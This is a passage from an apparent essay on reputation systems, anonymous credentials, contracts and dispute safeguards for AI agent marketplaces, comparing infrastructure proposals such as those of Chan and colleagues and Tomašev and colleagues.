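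Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that contracts may work better than reputation because they state the incentives openly, whereas a reputation leaves the model to interpret somebody's history. It adds that other versions of reputation might do better. Contracts also need someone who can see what happened, such as who bent a wheel. Recording the contract on a blockchain doesn't remove that need. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic blockchain contracts don't work without a reliable digital link to the facts.

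Insurance compensates the buyer but may not deter the seller. Chan and colleagues discuss it together with rollbacks, which undo an agent's action, such as a mistaken payment. Free rollbacks would give users less reason to watch their agents, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging premiums or making users bear part of the loss. An insurer that set premiums by past claims would also be keeping a record, but it wouldn't need to publish it.

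### Proof without a dossier

A buyer's agent often needs only a yes or no: may this party sell, and is it in good standing? *Virtual Agent Economies* describes how a digital credential can answer:

1. A marketplace signs a statement about the seller, for example that the seller has no unresolved complaints.
2. The seller's agent stores the statement.
3. A buyer's agent asks to see it and checks the signature.

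The landlord's agent can't look up such a statement in a public registry, because the seller holds it and chooses when to show it. Credentials can also expire. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two dates, after which the permission lapses by itself.

A credential is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing any checks. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

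A credential can still identify someone. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a kind that lets a website confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person and that the person allowed the action. Even a statement without a name can identify someone over time if buyers compare records and recognise the same signature.

BLACR, a system that the cryptographers Au, Kapadia and Susilo published in 2012, lets people carry a reputation while staying anonymous. Applied to the bicycle market, it would work roughly like this:

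1. The seller proves their identity once and gets a credential containing a secret number that only the seller knows.
2. For each sale, the seller's software turns the secret into a new tag. Nobody else can tell which tags belong to the same seller.
3. The buyer can put the tag on a list, with points for good or bad conduct.
4. Before the next sale, the seller's software proves mathematically that the points on all the seller's own tags add up to enough. The new buyer learns that this is true, but not the total or who the seller is.

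A cheat can't leave out the bad tags, because the proof covers the whole list. But the issuer has to make sure nobody gets a second credential. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions two ways to check that an account belongs to a unique human: scanning people's irises or having verified people vouch for newcomers. The first requires people to trust whoever runs the scanner, and the second disadvantages people who know nobody in the system.

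The proof takes more work as the list grows, and a pass or fail result hides the reason for a bad mark. A landlord could also demand that applicants prove their good standing as bicycle sellers. Cryptography doesn't prevent that, so a rule would have to forbid it.

Agents had simpler tools in 2026. The x402 system, launched in May 2025, lets them pay for digital services. Like the ERC-8004 registries and Ant Group's APASS, it doesn't appear to use anonymous credentials that carry a reputation. *TessIndex* (2026) concludes that the agent economy still lacks a shared system for handling reputation and disputes across organisations.

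### Safeguards for scores

Some agents will keep scores anyway, and the people they score need a way to find out and object. Data-protection law gives many of them rights of access and explanation, but an agent could easily do more than the law requires. When it marks a seller down, it could tell the seller, "The wheel arrived bent, so next time we'll ask for tracked shipping." The seller might reply the same day with a photograph showing the wheel intact before the courier collected it. An agent that suspects fraud can describe the event without revealing its detection methods.

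Contacting flagged people also clears more of them than waiting for complaints. The fraud system described earlier flagged 585 customers, of whom 495 were honest. If a $5 phone call settles each case, calling all 585 costs $2,925, or about $6 for each honest customer cleared. If the company waits for complaints instead, and one honest customer in five complains, 396 honest customers stay flagged.

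An appeal to a human can fail if the human just accepts what the software decided. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this and suggest making reviewers justify their decisions in uncertain cases. They also warn against including people in the process merely to take the blame. A reviewer who sees only "0.33" has little choice but to accept it, so the agent should record its reasons, including the original report and what it didn't know. It should also record where it sent the score, so that any correction can be sent to the same recipients.

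### What the infrastructure proposals recommend

Proposals for agent infrastructure disagree about how much should depend on reputation. Chan and colleagues describe nine kinds of infrastructure, none of which is a reputation system. They propose linking agents to people or companies but showing the link only to authorised parties. An intermediary could keep the bicycle seller's name confidential unless a cheated buyer took legal action. Chan and colleagues mention reputation mainly as something a developer might not let agents take elsewhere, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google.

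Tomašev and colleagues rely on reputation much more. In their framework, agents with a good reputation work with little supervision, while those with a poor one face spending limits and mandatory checks. If an agent's score drops suddenly, the system cancels its permissions at once. Signed statements about completed tasks go into a permanent log. *The Agent Economy* likewise proposes lasting negative credentials for misconduct, and *TessIndex* would tie reputation to identity permanently. Permanence stops cheats from rewriting their past, but it also prevents old records from fading.

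The proposals treat humans and agents differently in some respects. Chan and colleagues want confidentiality for the people behind agents, since losing anonymity could endanger some of them and discourage whistleblowers. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents that manage people should respect the dignity of human work, and that contracts should protect workers as strictly as clients. But they also want human participants to maintain a "reputational standing" to limit fraud, and they don't propose keeping records on people for less time than records on software. An operator can replace an agent that has a bad entry in a permanent log, but a courier whom an agent hires for a day can't escape a bad entry that way.
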